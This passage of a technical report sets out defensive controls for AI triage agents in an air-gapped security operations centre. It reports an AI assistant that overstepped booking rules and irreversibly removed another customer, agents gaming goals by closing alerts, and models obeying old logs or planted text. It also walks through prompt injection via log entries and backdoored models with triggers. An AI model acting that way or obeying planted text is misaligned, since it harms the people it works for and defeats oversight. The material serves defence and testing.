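Results for filters vary widely. Shah tried filters from Microsoft, Google and an open-source project, and none caught more than one of the 32 planted texts, although they recognised the same texts outside a log. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026), a local 14-billion-parameter model checked log entries before the agent read them. It caught 94.5% of 200 hostile texts and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries. Without the filtering software, the same model caught 25.0% of the hostile texts.

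Differences in the test material probably explain part of the gap. Koutidis and colleagues took three-quarters of their texts from public collections of harmful requests, which look out of place in a log, while many of Shah's texts looked like routine maintenance notes.

A filter that catches 94.5% of hostile texts won't stop a persistent attacker. If each text has a 5.5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%. The filter also raised the median time per request from 0.3 to 14 seconds on the researchers' computer. Putting a smaller, faster model in front cut the time to 0.2 seconds, but this setup caught only 58% of the hostile texts.

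Newer models resist prompt injection better, but a determined attacker still gets through. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested models against an automated attacker that could learn from its failures. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in 66 of 100 scenarios. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one. The scenarios involved everyday tools such as booking systems, and the planted text asked for harmless actions, so a model might resist more often in a SOC.

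An attacker behind an air gap would also get much less feedback on each attempt. But if the SOC runs an open-weight model, an attacker who learns which one can practise on a copy elsewhere.

Resisting known attacks is weak evidence that a model is secure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, the predecessor of one of the models that failed 99 times in 100. CAISI's own automated attacks succeeded, although they took longer than against other open-weight models. A newer model isn't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark in which 19.6% of attack runs succeeded on average, GPT-5.4 did worse than the older and smaller GPT-5-Nano. A SOC should therefore repeat its prompt-injection tests whenever it changes the model.

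### What the air gap prevents

An air gap prevents a manipulated agent from sending logs to an attacker's server or downloading a malicious program from one, which are two of the results that worry companies most. Any attempt to do either should raise an alert, since the agent has no reason to contact an outside address. Data could still leave more slowly, for example if the agent copied secrets into a report that somebody later exported.

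Three kinds of damage need no internet connection:

- The agent closes an alert about a real attack.
- The agent isolates a healthy server, doing the attacker's work for them.
- The agent moves data between compartments, which are subdivisions of classified information that only people with specific approval may see.

An insider or a spy already on the network would also want these results, so Hermann's concern that adversaries might hijack defensive AI applies to isolated networks too.

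The controls below are in the order a SOC would install them. US agencies normally choose security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST plans to select controls for single AI agents in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but the project page listed no draft of that selection in October 2026. For now, each SOC has to work out for itself how these controls match the catalogue.

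### Read-only access and a separate identity

An agent should start with an account that can search logs and look up users and machines but cannot change anything. Planted text then can't get the agent to make changes during an investigation. Shah found that telling Llama not to use the tools that make changes wasn't enough, so the SOC has to withhold them.

Closing an alert is a change, so an agent with read-only access can only recommend it. Permission to close alerts comes later, one alert type at a time.

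A member of staff can run the test without AI. They sign in with the agent's account and try to edit a detection rule, disable a dummy user and write to a shared folder, and every attempt should fail.

The second control is to give each agent its own identity and credentials, the keys or tokens used to authenticate software. In the Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made the requests. Records in a SOC would be similarly misleading if an agent used an analyst's account, because the alerts it closed would be logged under the analyst's name.

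The guidance recommends keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent or key not on it. It also recommends issuing credentials that expire when the job is done and checking permissions on every request. If the software checks only at start-up, an agent can keep using a permission that staff have since withdrawn.

Elastic's agents finish an investigation in under three minutes, so a credential that lasts 15 minutes should be long enough for similar work. An action that waits for a person's approval should get its own credential after the approval. Short-lived credentials depend on accurate clocks, and an isolated network can't use internet time services, so the SOC needs a reliable clock inside the network. Otherwise, valid credentials may fail or expired ones may keep working.

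To test this control, staff can save a copy of a credential, wait until it expires and try to use it. They can also remove an agent from the register during an investigation and check that its next request fails.

### A fixed list of actions

The system that Koutidis and colleagues built shows how software outside the model can enforce a list of permitted actions. Their model cannot write commands. It can only pick an action from a short list, such as blocking an address or stopping a program, and supply a target. The software then makes three checks:

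1. The action is on the list.
2. The target has the right format, such as a valid network address.
3. The finished command uses only approved programs and contains no suspicious characters.

This prevents an attacker from using the agent to run arbitrary commands. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model is untrusted and fixed code checks its output before anything happens.

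A fixed list of actions doesn't ensure that the agent picks the right action or the right target. Koutidis and colleagues fed 54 alerts from three simulated attacks into their system, and the model proposed 41 actions. For password guessing, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. For a malicious program, it proposed stopping a program but named the wrong target, an error the researchers say their format check would have rejected. For a misused account, it proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

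The system held all 41 actions for human approval, so no wrong action took effect. The researchers count the last four as contained because blocking an address is on the list. That is less reassuring on an isolated network, where nearly every address belongs to a colleague's computer or one of the organisation's servers.

The software should therefore also check the target against the asset inventory, refuse to act on mission systems and limit how many machines the agent can isolate in an hour. The list should be shorter than the researchers' list. Theirs includes deleting files and disabling users, but under the rules described earlier, people decide on deleting records and disabling privileged accounts.

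To test the checks, staff can bypass the model and send bad requests straight to the software. These should include an action that isn't on the list, a permitted action aimed at a mission server, and one more isolation than the hourly limit allows. Testing through the model would prove less, because a model that is working properly might never send a bad request. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has issued separate guidance on the software around the model, which it calls the harness.

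### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

The component that reads untrusted text should not also be the one that changes the network. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. David C repeats the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Almost anyone on the network can write text that ends up in a log, so a component that reads logs should have no power to act.

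The reading component searches the logs and fills in a form with a few fixed fields, such as the alert number, a verdict from a short list and the reference numbers of the log entries that support the verdict. The acting component is ordinary software that receives only the form. This prevents planted text from reaching anything that can isolate a machine.

Splitting the work among several models doesn't have the same effect if they pass free text to each other. For example, Elastic's final agent reads a case file that other agents wrote, and those agents could copy planted text into it.

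A manipulated reader can still choose the wrong verdict on the form. When Pandey and Bhujang allowed only fixed answers, one kind of planted text still made the model label 33% of attacks harmless, compared with 15% with marked fields alone. Before the acting software closes an alert, it should therefore confirm that the cited records exist and concern the right machine and time, and that the reader completed every search required for that alert type.

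Staff can test the separation with a harmless marker, such as a made-up word in a file name. They trigger an alert on that file and search everything the acting component received. If the word appears there, free text is getting through.

### Limits that follow classification and need to know

People on a classified network may see information only if they have the right clearance and need it for their work. A SOC agent with access to every log could break that rule by putting a fact from one compartment in a report for an analyst who isn't allowed to know it. The Five Eyes guidance recommends narrow access in general but doesn't deal with classification levels, so a government SOC has to write its own rules for them.

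A workable rule is that the agent may retrieve a record only if both the agent and the analyst who will read the report have access to it. The report should then carry the highest classification of anything the agent read, even if the final text seems harmless, until an authorised person lowers it. The safest arrangement is a separate copy of the agent for each compartment, with its own credentials and stored cases.

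An agent that looks up how analysts closed similar alerts, as Elastic's agents do, might retrieve a case from another compartment. The software that runs the model may also keep recent text in memory to save time, so copies of the agent that would otherwise share a server need separate memory or separate machines.

These limits can make an attack that crosses two compartments harder to detect, because it may look minor in each and no single copy of the agent will see both halves. A few analysts with access to both compartments need to compare the alerts, or an approved system can pass them basic facts such as the time and machine name.

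To test the limits, staff place a dummy record in one compartment and ask the agent in another to find it, both directly and by raising a similar alert. The agent should return nothing, because even a message such as "one restricted record found" would reveal that the record exists.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents in enclaves where they cannot write to logs. This stops a manipulated agent, or an intruder with its credentials, from erasing the evidence. The SOC still needs a record of what the agent did, so the software that carries out the agent's requests should record every search, result, refusal and action. The agent's report should link to this record but never replace it.

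Saving the full text of every investigation takes a lot of space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes that point to the full text. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The SOC has to keep the original logs as long as the record points to them, because a hash can show that a log has changed but cannot restore it.

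Hashes can also protect the order of the records. If each record's hash covers the previous hash as well, then

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the formula. Changing or removing an old record then makes every later hash wrong. An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so the SOC should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere that administrator can't reach, such as a write-once disk held by the security office.

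To test the log, staff can change one record in a copy and check that verification fails at that point. They should also try to delete a record using the agent's account.

Somebody has to review these logs. David C notes that attackers usually need several attempts to get an attack right, so failed requests can be an early warning. If the agent asks for an action that isn't on its list, the software should alert a person directly, and the same agent shouldn't investigate the request.

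### A stop switch

The last control is a switch that lets people stop the agent while the rest of the SOC keeps working. The switch should cancel the agent's credentials and block the software that carries out its actions, because a manipulated model may not stop when told to. Anyone on shift should be able to use the switch without asking a manager, since stopping an agent by mistake does far less harm than letting a manipulated one continue.

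When the agent stops, the SIEM should keep collecting logs and raising alerts. Alerts that the agent was investigating should return to the queue as unreviewed. The software should cancel isolation requests that it hasn't carried out and show them to an analyst. Machines that are already isolated should stay isolated until a person has checked them, because some may have been isolated for good reason.

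The SOC can't do all the agent's work by hand. In the earlier example, five analysts spend a total of 30 hours a day investigating, at 13.1 minutes per alert. Without the agent, they could investigate about 137 of the day's 10,000 alerts, or 1.4%. The SOC therefore needs to decide in advance which alerts come first, and can use the simple ranking method that Uetz and colleagues tested. It may also want a separate switch for each permission, so that it can stop the agent from closing alerts or isolating machines but let it keep gathering evidence.

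The SOC should test the switch during a normal shift, without warning the analysts, to check both that the agent stops and that analysts can take over its alerts. It should measure how long the agent can still act after someone uses the switch, whether any alerts disappear, and how soon analysts start on the most important ones.

US agencies now treat misbehaving agents as a type of security incident. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency have listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents.

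### Faults without an attacker

An agent can do damage even when nobody has manipulated it. In August 2026, ASD (2026) issued a notice about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. According to an ABC News report cited in the notice, the assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

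An agent can achieve its stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted, which ASD describes as specification gaming. A SOC could cause this by choosing a goal badly. An agent told to keep the alert queue short could close more alerts, and one told to stop repeated alerts from a server could isolate the server.

An agent may also mistake old information for instructions. For comparison, Shah included ten harmless sets of logs, some of them reports of past incidents that listed repairs staff had already made. Llama 3.3 70B executed dangerous commands in 22 of 50 runs on these logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in nine. SOC records are full of such reports, so an agent that reads last month's case might isolate a machine that staff have since cleaned and returned to service.

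The seven controls also help here because they restrict the agent whatever the cause of its error. If the gym assistant's account had been able to change only its own user's bookings, the assistant could not have removed the other customer. Tampering with a model before delivery is a separate problem that import checks have to address.

An attacker may want only one alert closed, but a fault can repeat on every similar alert until somebody notices. The SOC should limit searches per alert and closures per hour for each detection rule, and the software should pause the agent when it exceeds either limit. If a rule normally leads to 20 closures a day and the agent closes 200 by noon, an analyst should check a sample before the agent closes any more.

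### A planted log entry, step by step

Suppose an intruder controls an office workstation on a classified network and starts an unfamiliar program. The intruder has written in the program's description that security staff have already approved it and that it needs no further investigation. The SIEM raises an alert about a new program. The SOC has tested this alert type, and the agent may close such alerts if an approved change explains them.

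In the worst case, each of the early steps fails. The filter doesn't flag the text as hostile. The reading component treats it as true, enters the verdict "harmless, approved change" on the form, and cites the log entry that contains the description.

| Control | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | The reading component cannot close the alert itself and can only submit the form |
| Separate identity | The request carries the name of this agent and this investigation |
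| Fixed list of actions | Closing is on the list for this alert type, but only with a matching change record. The form cites none, so the software refuses and escalates the alert |
| Separate reader and actor | The intruder's text never reaches the software that makes this decision |
| Classification limits | They play no part, because every record belongs to the same compartment |
| Protected logs | The original entry and the refused request both survive |
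| Stop switch | The shift lead can suspend closures of this alert type during the investigation |

The evidence requirement in the fixed list stops the attack because the software looks for the approval in the change records, which ordinary users can't write to, and ignores any claim of approval in the log entry.

The analyst sees an escalated alert with the reason "Closure refused: no change record for this program on this machine". The original log entry appears below it, with the description labelled as text supplied by the program. The screen also lists the searches the agent ran and those it skipped. It hides the agent's summary until the analyst has reached a verdict, because summaries were the easiest output to manipulate in Pandey and Bhujang's test.

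An unfamiliar program is suspicious if it puts text in the logs describing itself as approved. The analyst searches the rest of the logs for similar text, reopens any alerts that the agent closed after reading such text, and investigates a probable intrusion on the workstation.

The controls would not stop every version of this attack. If the intruder had also stolen an account that can edit change records, they could create a matching approval and the software would close the alert. The SOC can make this harder by requiring two people to approve each change and by checking a sample of the approvals behind closed alerts. Planted text might also cause the agent to skip the search that would have revealed the intrusion. The list of required searches guards against this only if it includes that search.

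The SOC should add cases like this to its monthly seeded attacks, using harmless planted text. CAISI advises adapting the attacks as defences improve, trying each one several times, and examining results for each task as well as the average. For a SOC, the most useful figure is the number of planted texts that led to a closed alert with every control running. If 2 of 50 did, staff should find out which control should have stopped each one, and suspend closures of those alert types until they have fixed the controls that failed.

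## Bringing models, detection rules and threat intelligence across the boundary

A SOC has to bring files into its network from outside to replace its agent's model or to look for a newly discovered kind of attack. AI models are files of tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and a SOC might replace its model once or twice a year. Detection rules are small text files that can change daily. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, including descriptions of their methods and lists of indicators, which are details that identify a known attack, such as the hash of a malicious file or the address of a server that attackers control.

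### Three routes into the network

The simplest route is removable media. Staff copy the files to a disk, scan it on a separate computer and carry it in. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require staff to scan everything for malicious and active content (content that can run, such as macros), quarantine whatever fails and log every transfer. The person who carries out a transfer is accountable for it. Removable media is the only route for a ship or locked room with no outside link, and a disk can hold even the largest model. But this method relies on people following the procedure every time, as the infected drives in Japan's army showed, so it is a poor choice for daily updates.

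A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, typically through an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who got in through a diode could not take data out the same way. The receiving side can't report that part of a file is missing, however, so the sender has to repeat the data or add error-correction data. The sender can split a model file into pieces and include a signed list of their hashes. If one piece arrives damaged, someone inside can phone and ask for it again.

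A cross-domain solution inspects data as well as moving it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires one wherever a Secret or Top Secret network connects to a network in a different security domain. The paths into and out of the more secret network must be separate, with independent checks on each. Filters let through only approved file types, check that each file follows the rules of its format, scan it with several antivirus engines and block anything they can't inspect. Some cross-domain solutions have a built-in diode, such as the one described in Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl’s XD Bridge ST™ Achieves National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office* (2025).

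In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the security requirements for cross-domain products and oversees their testing, according to its *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. It keeps the detailed standards on government sites, so outsiders can't check a product against them. Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision* says the laboratory assessment takes months and includes attempts to break into the product, so a SOC should buy one that has already passed.

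| Import | Typical size | Best route on a connected classified network | Route for a standalone enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 18 to 810 gigabytes | Diode, or a disk if the filters can't handle the file | Disk |
| Daily detection rules | A few megabytes | Cross-domain solution | Disk, weekly or with each visit |
| Indicators and vulnerability lists | A few megabytes a day | Cross-domain solution | Disk, weekly or with each visit |
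| Written intelligence reports | A few megabytes each | Cross-domain solution that converts them to plain text | Disk, after the same conversion |

Getting a model through inspection is harder than sending it over the connection, which is rarely too slow. At one gigabit per second, a 62-gigabyte model takes about eight minutes to cross and an 810-gigabyte model less than two hours. But a content filter built for office documents may not recognise a file of model weights, and under the Australian rules it must then block the file. Filters also stop unpacking an archive that exceeds their limits on memory or disk space. The SOC should therefore ask the operators of the cross-domain solution to add the model's file format and size to the permitted list months before the first transfer.

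Filters can also make documents safer by changing them, for example by turning a PDF into plain text. This works well for intelligence reports, although the text may still contain instructions aimed at the agent. It doesn't work for models, because changing even one byte of a model file changes its hash, so the developer's signature no longer matches.

On a classified wide-area network, one site can import a model and pass it to the others over internal servers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed US defence, intelligence and energy officials to start, by early October, joint exchanges for data and models that are accessible from multiple enclaves. A shared exchange saves each SOC from repeating the import checks, but one bad import could reach every SOC that uses the exchange.

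### One model update, step by step

Suppose a SOC wants to replace a 62-gigabyte open-weight model with its successor. The main official advice is in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a copy of Australian guidance. Agencies from seven other countries, including the United States and Britain, co-signed a revised version in March 2026, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). The guidance doesn't specify who should sign off each step or how long each should take, so the sign-offs and times below are planning suggestions.

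| Step | Who signs | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the model from a known source | Model engineer | 1 |
| 2. Verify the signature and hash | A second engineer | Same day |
| 3. Record components and licence | Model engineer and contracts officer | 3 |
| 4. Scan for executable content | Security engineer | 1 |
| 5. Test outside the network | Test lead | 5 |
| 6. Transfer | Officer responsible for data transfers | 1 |
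| 7. Repeat the tests inside | SOC test lead | 5 |
| 8. Run beside the old model | SOC manager | 30 |
| 9. Approve | The official who accepts security risks for the network | 3 |
| 10. Keep the old version ready | Shift lead, after a rehearsal | During step 9 |
| Total | | 49 |

**Steps 1 and 2.** The engineer downloads the model from the developer's own account and notes the exact version. Anyone can upload an altered copy to a sharing platform under a similar name. NCSC New Zealand cites 2025 research in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular platforms and security checks did not flag them.

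The second engineer then uses the developer's public key to check the digital signature, a code the developer makes from the file's hash with the matching secret key. If the developer provides only a hash, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) require it to come over a secure channel. A hash on the same web page as the file gives little protection, because an attacker who could replace the file could probably replace the hash too.

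The engineer must also check whether the developer has cancelled the key, perhaps because someone stole it. Software often checks this online, which is impossible behind an air gap. The current list of cancelled keys should therefore accompany the model, so that the SOC can repeat the check inside.

**Step 3.** A component record, or bill of materials, lists what the product contains, so that the SOC can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. For an agent, the record should cover the weights, the software that runs them, the template that arranges the instructions and the number of bits used for each parameter, because a change to any of these can change the agent's verdicts. It should also name the original model and its developer, because some agencies are not allowed to use models from certain countries. The contracts officer checks that the licence allows government use and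 doesn't depend on a periodic online check.

**Step 4.** Model files in some formats can run code as soon as a program opens them. The Australian Signals Directorate requires a format that can't do this, such as safetensors, which stores only the model's numbers and their labels. The download may also include small programs that prepare text for the model, and the security engineer should remove these or review them like any other software.

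Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. The pieces do nothing until another program reassembles them. NCSC New Zealand says that compressing or retraining a model can disrupt such malware, but often reduces the model's performance. Either change also produces a new file that the developer's signature doesn't cover, so the agency would have to test the model again and sign the file itself.

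**Steps 5 and 6.** The test lead runs the model on an unclassified copy of the agent with all outgoing connections blocked, and investigates any attempt to connect. This is the easiest stage at which to discover that the new model formats its search requests differently or needs more memory. The transfer officer then confirms that all earlier signatures refer to the same hash and approves the transfer.

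**Step 7.** The SOC checks the hash again and replays old alerts. Real alerts belong in a test environment with at least the same security as the live network, so the SOC can't replay them on the unclassified copy.

**Step 8.** The new model runs in shadow mode on live alerts while the old one still makes the decisions. Running both at once takes enough memory to hold both. A small enclave with a single graphics card can instead save the day's alerts and run the new model on them overnight, as long as the software hides from it any records made after each alert.

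**Steps 9 and 10.** The approval should name the exact hash, the software versions, the agent's instructions and the alert types the agent may close. The shift lead keeps the old model with its software and instructions, because the old weights may not work with the new software. Rollback means restoring that complete set, and the team should rehearse it during a normal shift before the new model takes over.

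The SOC should decide in advance what triggers a rollback, such as two missed seeded attacks of the same type or a sudden rise in closures. After a rollback, analysts should reopen the alerts of the affected types that the new model closed, since the old model will not automatically reprocess them.

In a classified cloud region, the provider carries out most of the first six steps. The White House memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A SOC's contract should therefore fix the model version and require the provider to give notice before a change and keep the old version available for at least the 49 days that the update takes.

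Detection rules need a shorter procedure. An engineer checks the signature, reads the changes, runs the new rules on the previous day's logs to see how many alerts they raise, and keeps the old set. The engineer reads the changes because a faulty or malicious update could remove a rule as well as add one. With a cross-domain solution, all this can happen on the same day.

### How long new models take to arrive

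In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Published dates suggest the target is difficult but not unrealistic. Microsoft (2026) announced on 15 January that GPT-5.2 was available in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, about five weeks after OpenAI released it publicly.

Later models may have taken longer. *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), a guide updated in August 2026, still listed GPT-5.2 as a recent addition to the Secret and Top Secret clouds, though it may have omitted newer models. For comparison, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June (Fortune, 2026). On 4 August, 39 days later, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that government users could get the GPT-5.6 models through a connected, unclassified service.

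None of these dates accounts for a SOC's own tests. In the 49-day plan, the new model is running inside the network by day 16, which would meet the 30-day target if "deployed" means installed, but it is not allowed to close alerts before day 49. A SOC under pressure to meet the target should install the model quickly and keep the month of shadow mode.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Analysts who have learned where the old model tends to go wrong will need to learn where the new one does.

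### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well. The developer, a dishonest employee or someone who tampered with the training data could have planted a backdoor before the developer signed the file. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a record of how software was built doesn't by itself make the software trustworthy.

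A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase that makes it call any alert harmless. Seeded attacks are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the staff who write them don't know the trigger, so an agent that catches all 100 seeded attacks could still have a backdoor.

Researchers have built scanners that look for triggers. One of them, Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, prompts the suspect model to produce text and searches it for fragments of poisoned training examples that the model may have memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports detection of 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%), with no false alarms among 13 clean ones.

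Those 41 models had backdoors that always produced the same output. The scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a more variable backdoor, which made them write insecure code. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the scanner works on a 31-billion-parameter model.

The scanner also depends on the model outputting what it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive text about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. At that rate, a SOC would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one related to the backdoor, and somebody would still have to recognise it as suspicious.

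Another method examines the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But the two models had only about 360 million parameters each, which is tiny by current standards, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it. In eight models trained to hide the trigger, traces remained in parts of the weights, but the trigger no longer ranked first overall.

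Suppose a SOC believes there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner finds 87.8% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%. This calculation holds only for the kinds of backdoor the scanner was tested on. A capable state would presumably try its backdoor against the published scanners first, so a clean scan is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor from that state.

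A scan still takes little enough effort to include in step 5. The SOC can also have a model from an unrelated developer reinvestigate some of the alerts that the agent closed, since the two models are unlikely to share a trigger. If the second model performs like AIDA's investigator alone, it will wrongly escalate about 2% of harmless alerts. Rechecking all 9,873 daily closures in the earlier example would produce about 200 false disagreements a day, which is more than analysts could handle. Rechecking 300 would produce about six. The SOC should choose most of the 300 from alert types where a wrong closure would do the most harm.

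### What goes out of date, and how the SOC can tell

Lists of indicators age fastest because attackers can easily register a new domain or alter a file. A malicious file's hash is still a valid reason for suspicion years later, so an old list mostly causes missed attacks and few false alarms. Lists of known software vulnerabilities also age quickly as researchers and attackers find new ones. Detection rules age as attackers adopt methods that the rules don't describe.

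The model's reasoning goes out of date slowly, because its weights don't change and a login to an administrator's account from the wrong workstation is just as suspicious months later. But its knowledge of particular malware and software stops at the end of its training, so the SOC has to supply newer facts. User directories, asset inventories and change records come from inside the network, so the SOC can keep them current without importing anything.

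Each kind of staleness affects a different measurement:

| What is out of date | What happens | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Searches find no match for new malware | Fewer matches, and old activity that matches once a new list arrives |
| Vulnerability data | The agent treats weak software as safe | Vulnerable machines that appear only after an update |
| Detection rules | A new kind of attack raises no alert | Seeded attacks that the SIEM doesn't detect |
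| The model | The agent misreads evidence of newer methods | More misses on new seeded attacks, with no change on old ones |

An old indicator list is especially risky because agents often treat an empty search result as a sign of safety, as those in ALERT-BENCH did. The search tool should therefore return "no match in a list that is 45 days old" instead of just "no match".

Old detection rules are harder to notice because the agent's miss rate can stay the same. Suppose the SOC runs 100 seeded attacks, each of which can raise one alert. With current rules, 90 raise an alert, and an agent with a miss rate of 3.1% escalates about 87. With old rules, only 70 raise an alert, and the agent escalates about 68 at the same miss rate, so 19 fewer attacks reach an analyst. A SOC should report both the agent's miss rate and the share of seeded attacks that reach an analyst.

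This works only if the seeds include new methods. A cut-off SOC may not know about them, although staff can read public reports outside and write new seeds and rules by hand. When an update arrives, the SOC should run the new rules and indicators over all the logs recorded since the previous update and reopen any closed alert that matches, so it must keep its logs for longer than the longest gap it expects between updates.

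### Narrowing the agent's authority as its information ages

The agent should be allowed to close an alert only while all the information that justifies closing it is recent enough, but it should always be allowed to escalate. It may be able to keep closing alerts about repeated mail logins for months, because it does so using the user directory and the computer's own logs. Its permission to close alerts about unfamiliar programs may expire sooner, because that decision can depend on whether anyone has recently found the program to be malicious.

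The age of imported information should count from the day it was current outside the network. Otherwise, a slow import process would make old information look new. If a disk spends three weeks waiting for approval, its indicators are already three weeks old when they arrive.

The schedule below is an example for the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day. The age limits and numbers of extra alerts are invented, and each SOC should set its own from its seeded attacks and from what it finds in old logs after each update. The hours are for reviewing the extra alerts at 13.1 minutes each, in addition to the 127 alerts a day that the agent already escalates.

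| Age of outside information | Change in the agent's authority | Extra alerts for analysts per day | Total analyst-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | None | 0 | 27.7 |
| 30 days | "No match" in an indicator list no longer counts as a reason to close | 20 | 32.1 |
| 90 days | The agent also stops closing alerts about unfamiliar programs and possible software weaknesses | 100 | 49.6 |
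| 180 days | The agent closes only alert types that depend entirely on internal records and have passed new seeded attacks in the past month | 300 | 93.2 |

If each analyst investigates for six hours a shift, the SOC needs five analyst shifts a day with current information, six when it is 30 days old, nine at 90 days and 16 at 180 days. Few SOCs could triple their staff. A SOC that can't provide enough analysts should leave the extra alerts open in a ranked queue, or the official who accepts risks for the network can sign a temporary exception. The software should never let the agent keep its old authority merely because no update has arrived.

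The schedule also shows that an update can be worth a special trip. At 90 days, the extra alerts take about 22 hours of work every day, while sending someone on a two-day trip with a disk would take about 16 working hours in total. On a ship, a link too slow for a model may still carry a few megabytes of rules and indicators, so the crew should request those first.

When the update arrives, staff should first search the old logs with the new information and run new seeded attacks, then restore the agent's full authority one alert type at a time. The model can be much older than the indicators if it still passes those tests. Replacing it just because a newer one exists would start another 49-day update.

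### Why error reports cannot simply go to the vendor

Vendors of connected products often fix faults using logs and error reports collected from customers. A classified SOC can't send these to a vendor, because an agent's error report may contain the alert the agent was investigating, including user names, machine names and details of an operation. A crash file may expose more, because it may copy whatever was in memory, including parts of earlier investigations.

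The Australian Signals Directorate requires a person or system approved by the chief information security officer to review, authorise and digitally sign everything that leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. For manual exports, staff must check the signature and the protective markings, and search all text for keywords. The SOC must verify its complete transfer logs at least monthly.

Keyword searches won't catch every leak, because a report with no classified words may still reveal that a certain office works at night or that the SOC can't detect a certain attack. A manipulated agent could also hide information in the report. The agent should therefore never write anything that leaves the network, and a person should write the report from scratch.

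The best way to get a fault fixed is to reproduce it outside the classified network. Suppose the agent wrongly closes alerts whenever a machine's name contains an underscore, because its search tool drops that character and finds no records. An engineer who has seen the fault can build an unclassified copy of the system with the same software versions and an invented machine called "test_pc1". If the agent fails there too, the vendor can have the copy's complete logs, because they contain no data from the classified network. The engineer still needs permission to describe the fault outside, since the weakness itself may be classified.

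Some faults don't appear on the copy, perhaps because they depend on the volume of alerts or on an unusual log format. The SOC can ask the vendor for a diagnostic program that outputs only a version number, an error code from a fixed list and a few counts, so that a reviewer can check the output in minutes. Vendor staff with the right clearance can also examine the fault on site, and the SOC should include these visits in the contract before a fault occurs.

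If a report to the vendor needs two days of review on the way out and the fix needs five days of checks on the way in, three attempts take three weeks, not counting the vendor's own work. In the meantime, the SOC can roll back to the old version, correct the agent's instructions or stop it from closing the affected alerts. Even a one-line correction to the instructions can change verdicts on other alerts, so it has to pass the replay tests before the agent uses it on live alerts.
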